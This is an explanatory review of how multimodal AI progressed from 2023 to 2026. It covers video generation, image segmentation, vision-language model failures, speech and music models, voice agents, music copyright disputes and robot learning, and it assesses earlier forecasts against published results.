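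In January 2026, Runway tested whether people could tell videos made by its own Gen-4.5 model from real ones, and the results were closer to guessing. Each of 1,043 people watched ten real and ten generated five-second clips. The generated clips started from the first frame of a real video, which helped the model, but Runway made each one only once and did not pick the best. People were right 57.1% of the time. They did better with faces, hands and human actions (58% to 65%) than with animals and architecture (45% to 47%).

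Runway, which sells the model it was testing, put the result more dramatically, writing that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference. It counted only people with at least 15 correct answers out of 20, and 9.5% achieved that. The threshold is very demanding for such a short test. If every participant had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 8% would have passed. The result is therefore consistent with nearly everyone being slightly better than guessing, and is not evidence of a small group of experts among people who can't tell at all.

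The third test, *Synthetic Realities* (2026), covered historical footage, film and nature scenes. Its 87 participants were right 60% of the time. They recognised 43% of clips made from text as generated, and 79% of clips made from a still image. Shykula and colleagues, however, found that starting from a real image made clips from two of three models harder to detect. The two studies used different models and subjects, so neither method is clearly more convincing in general.

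### How the video forecasts turned out

Liang was right that video would become a major focus and that short clips would come first. He also suggested that people might lose the ability to recognise generated video during 2023, which was about two years too early. Most of Gen-2's clips could not have passed for recordings. By early 2026 five-second clips often fooled people, though they still did better than guessing overall. None of the three tests included Seedance 2.5 or any later model, and neither Runway nor Shykula and colleagues tested clips longer than five seconds.

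Liang had also told Stanford HAI, more broadly, that people expected any video they watched to be real and that this was beginning to change. An experiment with 100 people in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) supports him. Some participants watched AI videos and then human-made ones, while a control group saw only the human-made ones. Exposure to realistic AI videos disrupted people's confidence in the authentic ones.

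Zeta Alpha was right that coherent long video would take longer than short clips. Almost four years later, the leading products still generate 15 to 30 seconds at a time. Its doubt that scaling would be enough looks less justified. OpenAI described Sora's ability to render consistent three-dimensional space and persistent objects as "purely phenomena of scale". Scaling accounted for much of the progress on scenes of up to a minute, but Zeta Alpha's claim has still not been properly tested on film-length stories.

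In October 2023, the start-up roboticist expected that by 2026 realistic video would last about a minute before it began to look strange. This forecast was roughly right. A single clip lasts half a minute, and an extended one can run for several minutes, with the faults that DoNews described. Lambert's hope for compelling 3D worlds from text by the end of 2023 was too optimistic. Genie 4 comes close to what he described, but it arrived nearly three years later than he hoped.

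### What video generation owed to language models

Zeta Alpha also predicted that progress in language models would "trickle down" to computer vision. For video, this happened in two ways, both of which OpenAI described in its account of Sora.

People who post a video rarely describe everything in it, so a model trained on their descriptions learns little about which words correspond to which details. For Sora, OpenAI trained a separate model to write very detailed captions and used it to caption every video in the training set, as it had already done with still images for DALL-E 3. When a user typed a short request, a GPT model expanded it into a long description like the captions Sora had learned from.

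OpenAI reported that training Sora on detailed captions made its videos match their prompts better and improved their overall quality. It published no figures or comparison with the original captions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of Sora's improvement came from language models. The transformer and the idea of scaling it up also came from work on text.

Longer and sharper clips depended mostly on techniques specific to vision, including the compression network, spacetime patches and diffusion. The shape of the training videos also mattered. When OpenAI cropped them all to squares, as other developers commonly did, the model sometimes left its subject partly outside the picture. *Vorch-Human* attributes later gains to larger models, selected data and further training, not to better language models. Language models probably improved how well videos followed instructions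 much more than how real they looked.

### Outlining objects: Segment Anything

Meta's Segment Anything, released in April 2023, was one of the most successful vision systems of that year, and it hardly used language. It performs segmentation, which means finding the exact outline of an object in a picture. Earlier systems usually recognised a fixed list of categories, such as cars and pedestrians. With Segment Anything, a user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns its outline even if that type of object was not in its training data.

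A large network first converts the picture into numerical features, which takes most of the computation but is done only once per picture. A much smaller network then combines those features with the user's click and produces an outline in about a twentieth of a second. A click can be ambiguous, since someone who clicks on a shirt may mean the shirt, a button or the whole person, so the model offers three outlines and estimates how good each one is.

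The main obstacle was data, because few people had ever traced the outline of everything in a photograph. Meta solved this in three stages:

1. Human annotators traced objects with the help of an early version of the model, and Meta retrained the model on their work.
2. The model outlined the objects it was confident about, and the annotators added those it had missed.
3. The model outlined everything by itself, working from a regular grid of points on each picture.

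The resulting collection had 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million photographs, and almost all of the outlines came from the third stage. Meta had in effect used a model to produce the data its field lacked. This works for outlines because a person or a program can check them against the picture fairly easily.

*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* groups Segment Anything with CLIP as vision models that drew attention for handling tasks without specific training. Meta tested Segment Anything on 23 image datasets it had not been trained on, which fits Zeta Alpha's forecast that vision researchers would pay more attention to unfamiliar kinds of images in 2023. A second version, released in 2024, could follow an object through a video. A third, released in November 2025, could take a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outline every matching object.

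### Simple questions that multimodal models got wrong

Segment Anything could outline an object but not answer a question about it. Developers connected vision networks to language models to answer such questions, as DeepMind had done with Flamingo. By 2024 these combined models could describe complicated photographs and charts, so their failures on very simple drawings were surprising.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) introduced a set of these drawings, called BlindTest. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes several of the tasks:

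- count how often two lines cross, where the answer is usually zero, one or two
- name the letter in a word that has a red circle around it
- follow a coloured path between two stations on a diagram like an underground map
- decide whether two circles overlap, touch or have a small gap between them.

The drawings contain no context from which a model could guess the answer. Someone asked the colour of a banana in a photograph can say "yellow" without looking, but general knowledge does not help with counting crossings.

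The models did poorly at counting line crossings, so the researchers tried a task that looked easier, asking whether two large, filled circles touched or overlapped. The average accuracy was 86.7%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5, reached 93.6%. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and a person with normal sight would rarely miss one. Most errors came when the circles were touching or close together. GPT-4o did worst and sometimes made mistakes even when the gap between the circles was as wide as a circle's radius.

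The paper's subtitle attributes the problem to a failure "to translate detailed visual features into words". The weak point would then be the connection between the vision network and the language model. The researchers suggested that a model might answer correctly if it focused on the area between the circles. In a design like Flamingo's, the vision network processes the whole picture without using the question, and the language model then works from a condensed version. This version has enough detail to identify a dog on a beach but may lose a gap a few pixels wide.

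A better language model can't recover visual detail missing from its input, but it can obtain another view of the image. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning and then examine the new version. This improvement came from combining reasoning methods first built for text with ordinary image-editing tools.

The 2024 scores are for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and other models that their developers have since replaced several times, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 interpret images. Researchers were still using BlindTest in March 2026 to look for better ways to prompt models with images, which suggests that at least some models in use then still made mistakes on it.

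## Speech and music from 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, within weeks of most of the forecasts, Microsoft published VALL-E, which imitates a voice from a three-second recording, and Google published MusicLM, which makes music from a written description. Both represent sound as tokens and use transformers trained to predict them, much as a language model predicts text.

### How sound becomes tokens

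A digital recording is a list of measurements of the sound wave, often 24,000 for each second. Predicting them one at a time is slow, so engineers first shorten the list with a neural codec, a type of network originally meant for compressing audio. Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WavTokenizer*, describe a codec with three parts:

1. An encoder condenses each fortieth of a second of sound into a short list of numbers.
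2. A quantizer replaces that list with the closest match from a learned codebook of 4,096 entries. The number of the entry is the token.
3. A decoder turns a sequence of tokens back into sound.

A transformer generates speech or music by predicting new tokens, which the decoder turns into sound. A second of sound takes 40 tokens of 12 bits each, or 480 bits, compared with 384,000 bits in the original audio.

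This is still long compared with text. At 150 words a minute and 1.3 text tokens a word, a transcript has 3.25 tokens for each second of speech. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, measured a very similar average of 3.32 in a large collection of audiobook recordings. At 40 tokens a second, the speech itself needs about 12 times as many tokens as its transcript. Relating all those tokens to one another takes about 150 times the computation, because the computation grows with the square of the length.

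Older codecs needed many more tokens for each second of audio. One that Ji and colleagues used for comparison needed 900, because it passed each stretch of sound through nine quantizers, each recording detail the previous ones had missed. According to *RubatoCodec* (2026), recent tokenizers use 12.5 tokens a second, less than four times the rate of text.

### VALL-E and MusicLM

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a text-to-speech model trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. Earlier systems had used at most 600 hours, mostly clean studio recordings. The audiobooks came without transcripts, so the team generated them with a speech recogniser.

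VALL-E's codec produces 75 frames a second, each with eight tokens. One transformer predicts the first token of every frame in order, and another fills in the remaining seven levels, handling all the frames at once. So only 75 of the 600 tokens in each second of audio have to be generated one after another.

| Test on LibriSpeech | Best earlier system | VALL-E | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
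| Words a speech recogniser got wrong | 7.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Similarity to the speaker's voice, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 4.38 | 4.50 |

On a second collection, with more varied accents, listeners found VALL-E about as natural as real recordings, but its voices matched the speakers less well than real recordings did (3.81 against 4.29). Only 12 people judged naturalness and six judged similarity. VALL-E also slurred, skipped or repeated some words. Wang and colleagues believed that larger models and more data could almost solve the task. Seventeen months later, *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported matching human recordings on both collections. Both consist of people reading aloud, which is easier to imitate than conversation.

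Google's main obstacle in generating music from text was that few recordings come with a detailed description. *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk et al., 2023) got around this with a network that gives a piece of music and its description similar numerical summaries, as CLIP does for pictures. During training, the model was given summaries of the music itself, so it could learn from 280,000 hours of recordings without captions. When someone used it, it was given a summary of their text instead. The rest of the design came from AudioLM, which used coarse tokens for structure and fine ones for detail.

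Agostinelli and colleagues asked listeners to choose which of two ten-second clips better fitted a caption, and told them to ignore sound quality. MusicLM won 312 of its 600 comparisons, while the rival systems Riffusion and Mubert won 158 and 97, and real music won 472. MusicLM could extend a piece to five minutes by repeatedly continuing from the last 15 seconds, but the team left lyrics, better vocals and verse-and-chorus structure for later work.

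Both systems confirm the forecast by Eyal and a co-author that audio would advance in 2023, but it was an easy forecast because the research must have been well under way when they made it. The papers are better evidence that methods from text could spread to audio. Wang and colleagues explicitly tried to repeat the success of large text models by using far more data, although they did not test how much of VALL-E's improvement came from the extra data.

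### Why speech models are built on text models

Learning language from recordings alone is much harder than reading written text aloud, as VALL-E does. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study did not cover speech. Cuervo and Marxer (2024) filled that gap in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* by training more than 50 models on speech tokens. The loss followed the same kind of scaling law as in text, but the models' command of language improved far more slowly.

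On a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, scores grew with computing power raised to an exponent of 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. An improvement that takes ten times the computing power in text therefore takes 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400 times, in speech. The corresponding increase in speech was about 500 times for choosing the right ending to a story and about 36 times for merely staying on topic.

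The training data was part of the problem. Models trained on short, synthetically spoken children's stories understood stories better than models trained on the same amount of audiobooks, perhaps because an audiobook's plot unfolds over a longer stretch than the model can process at once. Two years later, *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) tested diffusion instead of next-token prediction. It concluded that scaling speech-only models further was impractical with the available data and computing power, unless researchers found a new way to represent speech or moved to models that combine speech with text.

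The two fields follow the same kind of law at very different speeds, which also explains why developers usually start from a trained language model. However, these models often reason worse when a question is spoken. Ye and colleagues suspected that the number of tokens was part of the cause. They kept a language model fixed and fed it speech at rates from 50 down to about two tokens a second, with the same total amount of information each time.

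The model answered spoken questions best at 4.17 and 6.25 tokens a second, slightly above the rate of text, and scores varied by up to a factor of four across the rates. High rates spread the meaning over too many tokens, while at very low rates each token held too much sound for the model to predict accurately. The experiment used only English speech and two sizes of one language model, so the best rate may differ for other languages and models. *FlexiSLM* (2026) found a similar lower limit, as quality fell only modestly at 6.25 tokens a second but speech sounds went missing at four.

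Token rate was a serious obstacle in 2022. Engineers now seem to have made more progress on it than on any other obstacle, since the best rates in these experiments are only one to two times the rate for text.

### From a chain of models to direct speech

The first voice version of ChatGPT used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Each step added delay, and the transcript left out the user's tone of voice. Advanced Voice Mode, which followed in 2024, used a single model to take in and produce sound, but it waited for silence before replying and could reply when the user had only paused mid-sentence.

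OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a third design, launched in July 2026. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. It passes difficult questions to a separate language model and keeps the conversation going until the answer arrives.

The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in early December 2026. The reasoning test consists of 1,000 spoken questions. The turn-taking test covers pauses, interruptions and short remarks such as "mm-hmm". In the service test, models handle simulated calls to airlines, shops and phone companies.

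| System | Reasoning | Turn-taking | Service tasks | Seconds before reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime (December 2024) | – | 89.8% | 27.9% | 1.49 |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 83.3% | 93.9% | 30.4% | 0.98 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort (May 2026) | 96.6% | 95.3% | 39.8% | 1.14 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 1.34 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% | 0.81 |
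| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 0.39 |
| Phonic 1.1, high effort | 99.5% | – | 82.8% | 0.80 |

Models improved most on service tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its combined ranking in June, no model completed more than 53% of these tasks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the site has since adopted a new version of the test. GPT-Realtime-2 has the same score in both listings, so either the two versions are about equally hard or the site carried over some older scores. GPT-Live also received extra instructions and faced a different simulated caller.

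Voice models that replied quickly used to answer less accurately. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a practical delay of about 200 milliseconds for Moshi, a full-duplex model from 2024, but Moshi answered only 4.4% of the reasoning questions correctly. StepAudio 3 Realtime answers 99.7% correctly but takes almost nine seconds to start speaking. OpenAI set GPT-Realtime-2 to low reasoning effort by default to keep delays short in live conversation, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Gemini 4 Live now largely avoids this trade-off, since it answers 98.3% of the questions correctly and starts speaking after 0.39 seconds.

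A model that starts speaking quickly can still be slow to help the caller. *Voice Agents* describes another test in which a model took its turn 96% of the time but needed 6.89 seconds to carry out a request and succeeded on the first attempt in only 60% of cases.

GPT-Live also provides a test of whether better language models improve other systems without new work on speech. It completed 59.3% of the service tasks when backed by OpenAI's Sol model at low effort and 74.5% when backed by Astra at medium effort. The voice model was the same, so the gain came from the language model or the extra effort. Turn-taking did not improve, scoring 97.3% with Sol and 94.9% with Astra. In conversations with real people, GPT-Live completed slightly more tasks with Sol than with Astra.

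The older chain design remains competitive at completing tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid participants spoke to two anonymous systems about the same everyday task, such as ordering a takeaway. A chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of the tasks, the third-best result, even though it used the small and dated GPT-4o Mini as its language model. The best direct model completed 94.7%.

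People preferred talking to some of the direct models. The gap in ratings implies that they would choose the favourite, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, over the ElevenLabs chain about 65% of the time. But that model completed only 74.6% of its tasks, and some conversations sounded as though a request had gone through when it had not.

### Turn-taking and less common languages

Turn-taking scores have risen quickly, from 30.3% for a September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 to 94.5% for Gemini 4 Live. Several models now score above 97%, so this test can't measure much further progress, but conversation is not a solved problem. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that recordings of people talking to each other teach a model general timing but not what people expect from an assistant in a given situation. For instance, someone reading out a card number wants the assistant to stay silent during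 the pauses. The paper proposes generating dialogues and adjusting them to people's stated preferences, because existing collections lack this information.

Languages with few recordings are a harder problem. Whisper's results had already shown that recognition depends strongly on the amount of training data, and generating speech seems harder than recognizing it. The translation model described in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) accepts speech in more than 70 languages but produces it in only 13. GPT-Live has a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in some languages. AI Productivity reports that in tests by Scale AI, GPT Realtime 1.5 answered in English about 20% of the time when people spoke to it in another language. High scores on English benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how well these systems work in most of the world's languages.

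### Caution about voice cloning

Wang and colleagues warned that criminals could use VALL-E to impersonate people or fool voice identification, and Microsoft did not release the model. Withholding it had little visible effect on research, as VALL-E 2 shows. The public could still clone voices, because ElevenLabs began offering the service in January 2023, the month of the VALL-E paper. Agostinelli and colleagues also wrote that they had "no plans to release models", citing the possible misuse of musicians' work, but Google opened MusicLM to test users that May.

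Developers still limit some products out of caution. GPT-Live speaks only in preset voices, and OpenAI has added safeguards to stop it from imitating real people. OpenAI chose these limits even though the technical problem of copying a voice from a short sample had largely been solved by 2024.

### Song generators and the fight over training data

In 2024, two American start-ups, Suno and Udio, gave the public tools that could turn a short description into a complete song with sung lyrics, which MusicLM had lacked. Plenty of recorded music was available for training, but little of it came with permission for that use. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both start-ups that June.

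Some of the companies later agreed on licences. By July 2026 Sony was the only major label without a Udio deal (Moon 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). Suno described its v6 model as a product of partnership with the music industry, but it had no agreement with Universal or Sony (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). The two labels sued Suno again in September, claiming that it had found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

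The new complaint lists 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, so the theoretical maximum is about $9 billion. Suno has also lost a case in Munich against GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Licences also create disputes. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians has sued two of the companies that had settled.

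The legal conflict has so far made song generation riskier and more expensive but has not stopped it. Suno released new models throughout the conflict. A court order against training on unlicensed recordings could change this, because developers would then have to rely on the catalogues they could license.

### AI songs in the charts

Benaich forecast in October 2023 that an AI song would reach the top ten within a year. The forecast was wrong, although the State of AI Report's publishers counted it as correct. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) dates the first AI-generated song anywhere on the Billboard Hot 100 to the summer of 2026, almost two years after the deadline. If that is right, no such song can have been in that chart's top ten by October 2024.

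The underlying expectation, that AI songs would become popular, has held up better. The first widely reported number one, "Walk My Walk", credited to Breaking Rust, was a weak example because it topped only Billboard's chart of country song downloads, which Pollstar called "an alarmingly specific chart". By June 2026 Wexler (2026) was calling an AI-made track the song of the summer in *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer*. In November an AI-generated ballad spent three consecutive days at number one on Melon, a major South Korean music chart, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026). That is the strongest result so far, though a chart position also reflects promotion and curiosity. It is often unclear how much of a song a person wrote or performed. "Rubberz", for example, came out under the name of an established Los Angeles rapper, so it is hard to say whether it would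 satisfy the AI Impacts surveys' question about composing a hit.

The supply of AI music has grown faster than the number of AI hits. News Radio KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music ‘stealing’ the charts* (2026) cites the streaming service Deezer as saying that AI music makes up about 44% of daily "downloads". This almost certainly means new tracks uploaded to the service, not what its customers listen to.

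Charts may soon stop being useful for grading such forecasts. In July 2026 the major labels asked chart companies around the world to exclude AI-generated songs (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). A month later the Australian industry body ARIA decided to remove them from its charts, while streaming services kept them available (Barnett, 2026, *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*).

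## Robots from 2023 to 2026

Roboticists had hardly any recordings of robot movements to train models on. In 2023 Google's researchers tried to get round this shortage by starting with models already trained on text and pictures from the web, then using the little robot data available to train them to control a robot.

### PaLM-E: plans based on pictures

SayCan, Google's planning system from 2022, used a language model that received only text, so a second network had to estimate what the robot could do in its current situation. PaLM-E, from March 2023, could take in the camera image itself. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, describe how it worked:

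1. A vision network converts the image into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, of the same length as those that represent text tokens in the language model PaLM.
2. The system places these vectors among the words of the instruction, so the transformer processes picture and text as one sequence.
3. PaLM-E writes the next step of a plan in ordinary words, such as "find a sponge".
4. A smaller model turns that step into movements. In the kitchen tests this was RT-1.
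5. PaLM-E receives a new image and writes the next step, changing the plan if something has gone wrong, until it outputs "terminate".

The team measured how much the web data helped in a simulation where a robot had to grasp and stack objects. Each of two planning tasks had only 320 training examples. A version trained on that robot's data alone succeeded 31% of the time on one task and 33% on the other. Training on a mixture of web pictures, text and data from other robots raised these rates to 74% and 75%, although robot data made up only 8.9% of the mixture.

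The comparison does not separate the effect of the web data from that of the other robots' data. The system also improved without any large-scale data, reaching 83% and 76% with a vision network that represented each object separately in three dimensions. Driess and colleagues gave no success rate for their kitchen trials, so the numbers are evidence about planning more than about physical work.

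### RT-2: movements written as tokens

PaLM-E still depended on another model for every movement. In *RT-2* (July 2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues took models that could answer questions about pictures and trained them to answer with robot movements, so they didn't need a separate model for movement. They called the result a vision-language-action model, a term roboticists still use.

1. The model receives a camera image and a question asking what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction, such as "pick up the apple".
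2. It answers with eight whole numbers, for example "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The first tells the robot whether to stop. The next three give the change in the gripper's position, the following three give its rotation, and the last gives how far it opens.
3. Each of the seven movement numbers has 256 possible values. For a change in position or rotation, 128 is the middle of the range and means almost no movement.
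4. Software converts the numbers into a command, the robot moves slightly, and the process starts again with a new image.

During this training, the team kept captions and questions about web pictures in the data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for one version and two-thirds for the other. The robot demonstrations came from the same collection used to train RT-1, so any advantage over RT-1 had to come from the web data, the larger model or both.

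The table gives success rates from about 6,000 trials. For unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it shows the harder of two sets of tests.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 55 billion parameters | RT-2, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 43% | 62% | 76% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds | 9% | 48% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | 14% | 35% | 33% |
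| Average of all unfamiliar tests, easy and hard | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that need knowledge from outside the robot data | 17% | 60% | 40% |

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks but about twice as good in unfamiliar conditions. The last row includes instructions such as moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. No robot demonstration had covered these, so the model must have used knowledge from the web. The 12-billion-parameter version may have done better in the other tests because its earlier training included robot images similar to the test scenes.

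Brohan and colleagues also compared ways of training the model. A version with 5 billion parameters trained from scratch averaged 9% on the unfamiliar tests. Starting from a trained vision-language model raised this to 42%, and mixing in web data during the robot training raised it to 44%. With 55 billion parameters, mixing in web data raised the average from 52% to 63%. This is some of the clearest evidence that robots could benefit from better language and vision models without new robot data.

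But RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data. It did badly at folding a towel, wiping with one, or picking things up by the handle, and in one test a pen rolled off the table as the robot pushed it. The largest version, which ran in a remote data centre, was also slow, sending the robot one to three commands a second.

### Combining data from many robots

Robots needed more robot data to learn new movements, and no laboratory had enough. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one collection of more than a million recordings, covering 22 types of robot. By late 2024 the collection had grown to about 2.5 million recordings.

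Different robots have different cameras, arms and controls. The team dealt with this quite crudely, choosing one camera view from each dataset and converting every movement to the same seven numbers. It did not align the robots' coordinates, so the same numbers could move two robots in different ways. The models had to infer from the image which robot they were controlling.

The researchers then retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on data from nine types of robot arm. The new RT-1 beat the method developed by the dataset's creators on four of five small datasets. It scored 73% on Google's large dataset, down from 92%, apparently because its 35 million parameters were too few for such varied data. RT-2, which has 55 billion parameters, scored 91%.

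O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in recordings of a small arm called WidowX but not in the Google robot's own recordings. The original RT-2 succeeded on 27.3% of these tasks, and the version trained on the combined data on 75.8%. Removing the main WidowX dataset from the training data lowered the second figure to 42.8%. A robot could therefore learn a skill from another robot's recordings, but most of the improvement depended on that dataset.

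The combined data made almost no difference to performance with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where the two versions scored 61% and 62%. Together with the RT-2 results, this suggests that web data mainly helps a robot recognise things and understand instructions, while robot data adds to what it can physically do. The team did not test the models on any type of robot missing from the training data.

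### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset contained about one year of recordings, which its owners had collected in less than a year. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as the one behind ChatGPT would take 100,000 years to collect.

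The first figure is plausible. By 2024 developers were training language models on 10 trillion or more tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 59,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, not counting any images.

The conclusion is weaker, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. If the total doubled every year, one year of data would grow to 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. Collection has already accelerated. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of people and machines handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, closing the gap would still take about 1,700 years.

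Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. RT-2, for example, did not need demonstrations to learn what an apple looks like. Goldberg's estimate is therefore a good measure of how little robot data exists, but it does not reliably predict when useful robots will arrive.

Goldberg disagrees with the optimists about when learning from data will produce general-purpose robots, not about whether it will. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who expected humanoid robots to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers "within a few short years".

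### Simulation, human video and working robots

Simulation is attractive because the amount of practice depends on computing power rather than on how many hours a real robot can work. Goldberg accepts that it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works less well for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulated practice had helped RT-1 handle objects it had never encountered in reality, but only with movements it had already learned. Goldberg's objection to simulation is strongest for skills that depend on delicate contact.

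Video of people is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video, a third of the gap. But flat video does not record exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions, and he does not expect computer vision to recover this accurately in the foreseeable future.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous, however much investors spend on training them. People handle things with the help of dense touch sensors in their fingertips and a sense of where their limbs are, and video records neither. Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes him as writing that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data." He adds that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded only after engineers had designed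 good ways to prepare the raw data, and that nobody has done this for touch.

Nvidia's EgoScale project, from February 2026, suggests that video is more useful than Goldberg expected. The project trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video labelled with hand movements, then adapted it to a robot hand. The hand did better on real tasks than it did without the video training. This weakens the objection about precision more than the one about touch. Cameras are evidently enough for some skilled tasks, but nobody has shown that they are enough for all the tasks a hand can do, including ones like finding a key in a pocket.

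Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots already doing commercial work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data in four years. Engineers can use the recordings to improve the machines and then teach them a related skill, such as stacking packages. Goldberg recommends making such robots reliable enough to sell by combining learned models with conventional engineering, in which separate, testable programs handle jobs such as planning the arm's path.

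The weakness of this plan is that the data lacks variety. Ambi had 22 times as much data as the largest general dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but all of it concerned packages. Goldberg acknowledges that most industrial robots repeat the same few movements and that general-purpose robots, which would produce more varied data, do not exist yet. The WidowX experiment also gives reason for caution, because a robot gained most from recordings of the skill it needed. A robot could realistically move from sorting packages to stacking them, but moving to cooking would probably require a lot of new data.

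### Scaling laws for robots

How much difference more data makes depends on the slope of the curve. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and found that 13% of them had tested models at more than one scale. They fitted a separate curve to each experiment:

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

D is the amount of training data, usually the number of demonstrations, and E is the error that more data cannot remove. The median α was 0.217, so halving the rest of the error takes about 24 times as much data (2^(1/0.217)). The equivalent figures are 56 times for model size and 736 times for computing power.

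Such a curve means that high reliability requires a very large amount of data. The median best success rate in the experiments was 70%. If E is zero, reducing failures from 30% to 1% takes 30^(1/0.217), or about 6 million, times as much data. With the mean exponent of 0.276, it takes about 220,000 times as much. These estimates differ too much for either to be reliable, but both are far beyond what a company could collect by repeating the same methods.

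Performance improved more slowly on unfamiliar tasks. Halving the error took about 6 times as much data for tasks the robot had seen in training (mean exponent 0.389) and about 88 times as much for unseen ones (mean exponent 0.155).

There is good reason to doubt the exact numbers. Many experiments had only two or three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three suitably placed points. The good fit that Sartor and Thompson report, a median R² of 0.93 against 0.60 for a straight line, is therefore partly a result of the method. They also concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, which left out 13% of the experiments, and all the figures for computing power come from one paper.

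The review concludes that robot performance improves faster with scale than language performance does. But it compares robots' failure rates with language models' prediction loss, which are different quantities, so the comparison is not evidence that robotics will catch up.

The type of data may matter more than the amount. Sartor and Thompson describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that varying the objects and surroundings helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same place. The study's scaling exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so two to five times as many objects or places was enough to halve the error. Lin and colleagues trained each model for a single task, which is easier than training one for many.

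Companies have since reported scaling laws from much larger experiments. Generalist AI trained models of several sizes on different amounts of its data, adapted them to particular tasks and measured how well they predicted the next movement. The error fell along a power law as the data increased. Models with about a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with more than 7 billion kept improving. EgoScale found that loss fell in a similarly regular way as the hours of human video increased.

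These experiments are better designed than most in the 2024 review because each changes one quantity over a wide range within a single system. But Generalist AI's law describes prediction error, not how often a robot completes its task. The company keeps its data private, so other researchers can't check whether the curve holds for different robots. The results justify collecting more data, but they don't show how much is needed to make a robot reliable.

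### What robots could do by late 2026

Since 2023, robots have improved faster at completing a task once on camera than at completing it nearly every time or doing paid work without an engineer nearby.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This was useful factory work, which had not been tried with RT-2. But 96% is low for a production line, where a robot that handled a part every 30 seconds would fail about five times an hour. Sartor and Thompson put the success rate required for many industrial and home uses at 99% or more.

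Specialised machines already do better. Goldberg says Ambi's sorters drop a package a few times an hour. By his figures, each package takes about seven seconds, which implies a success rate above 99%. The humanoid's advantage is that the same model can in principle learn other jobs.

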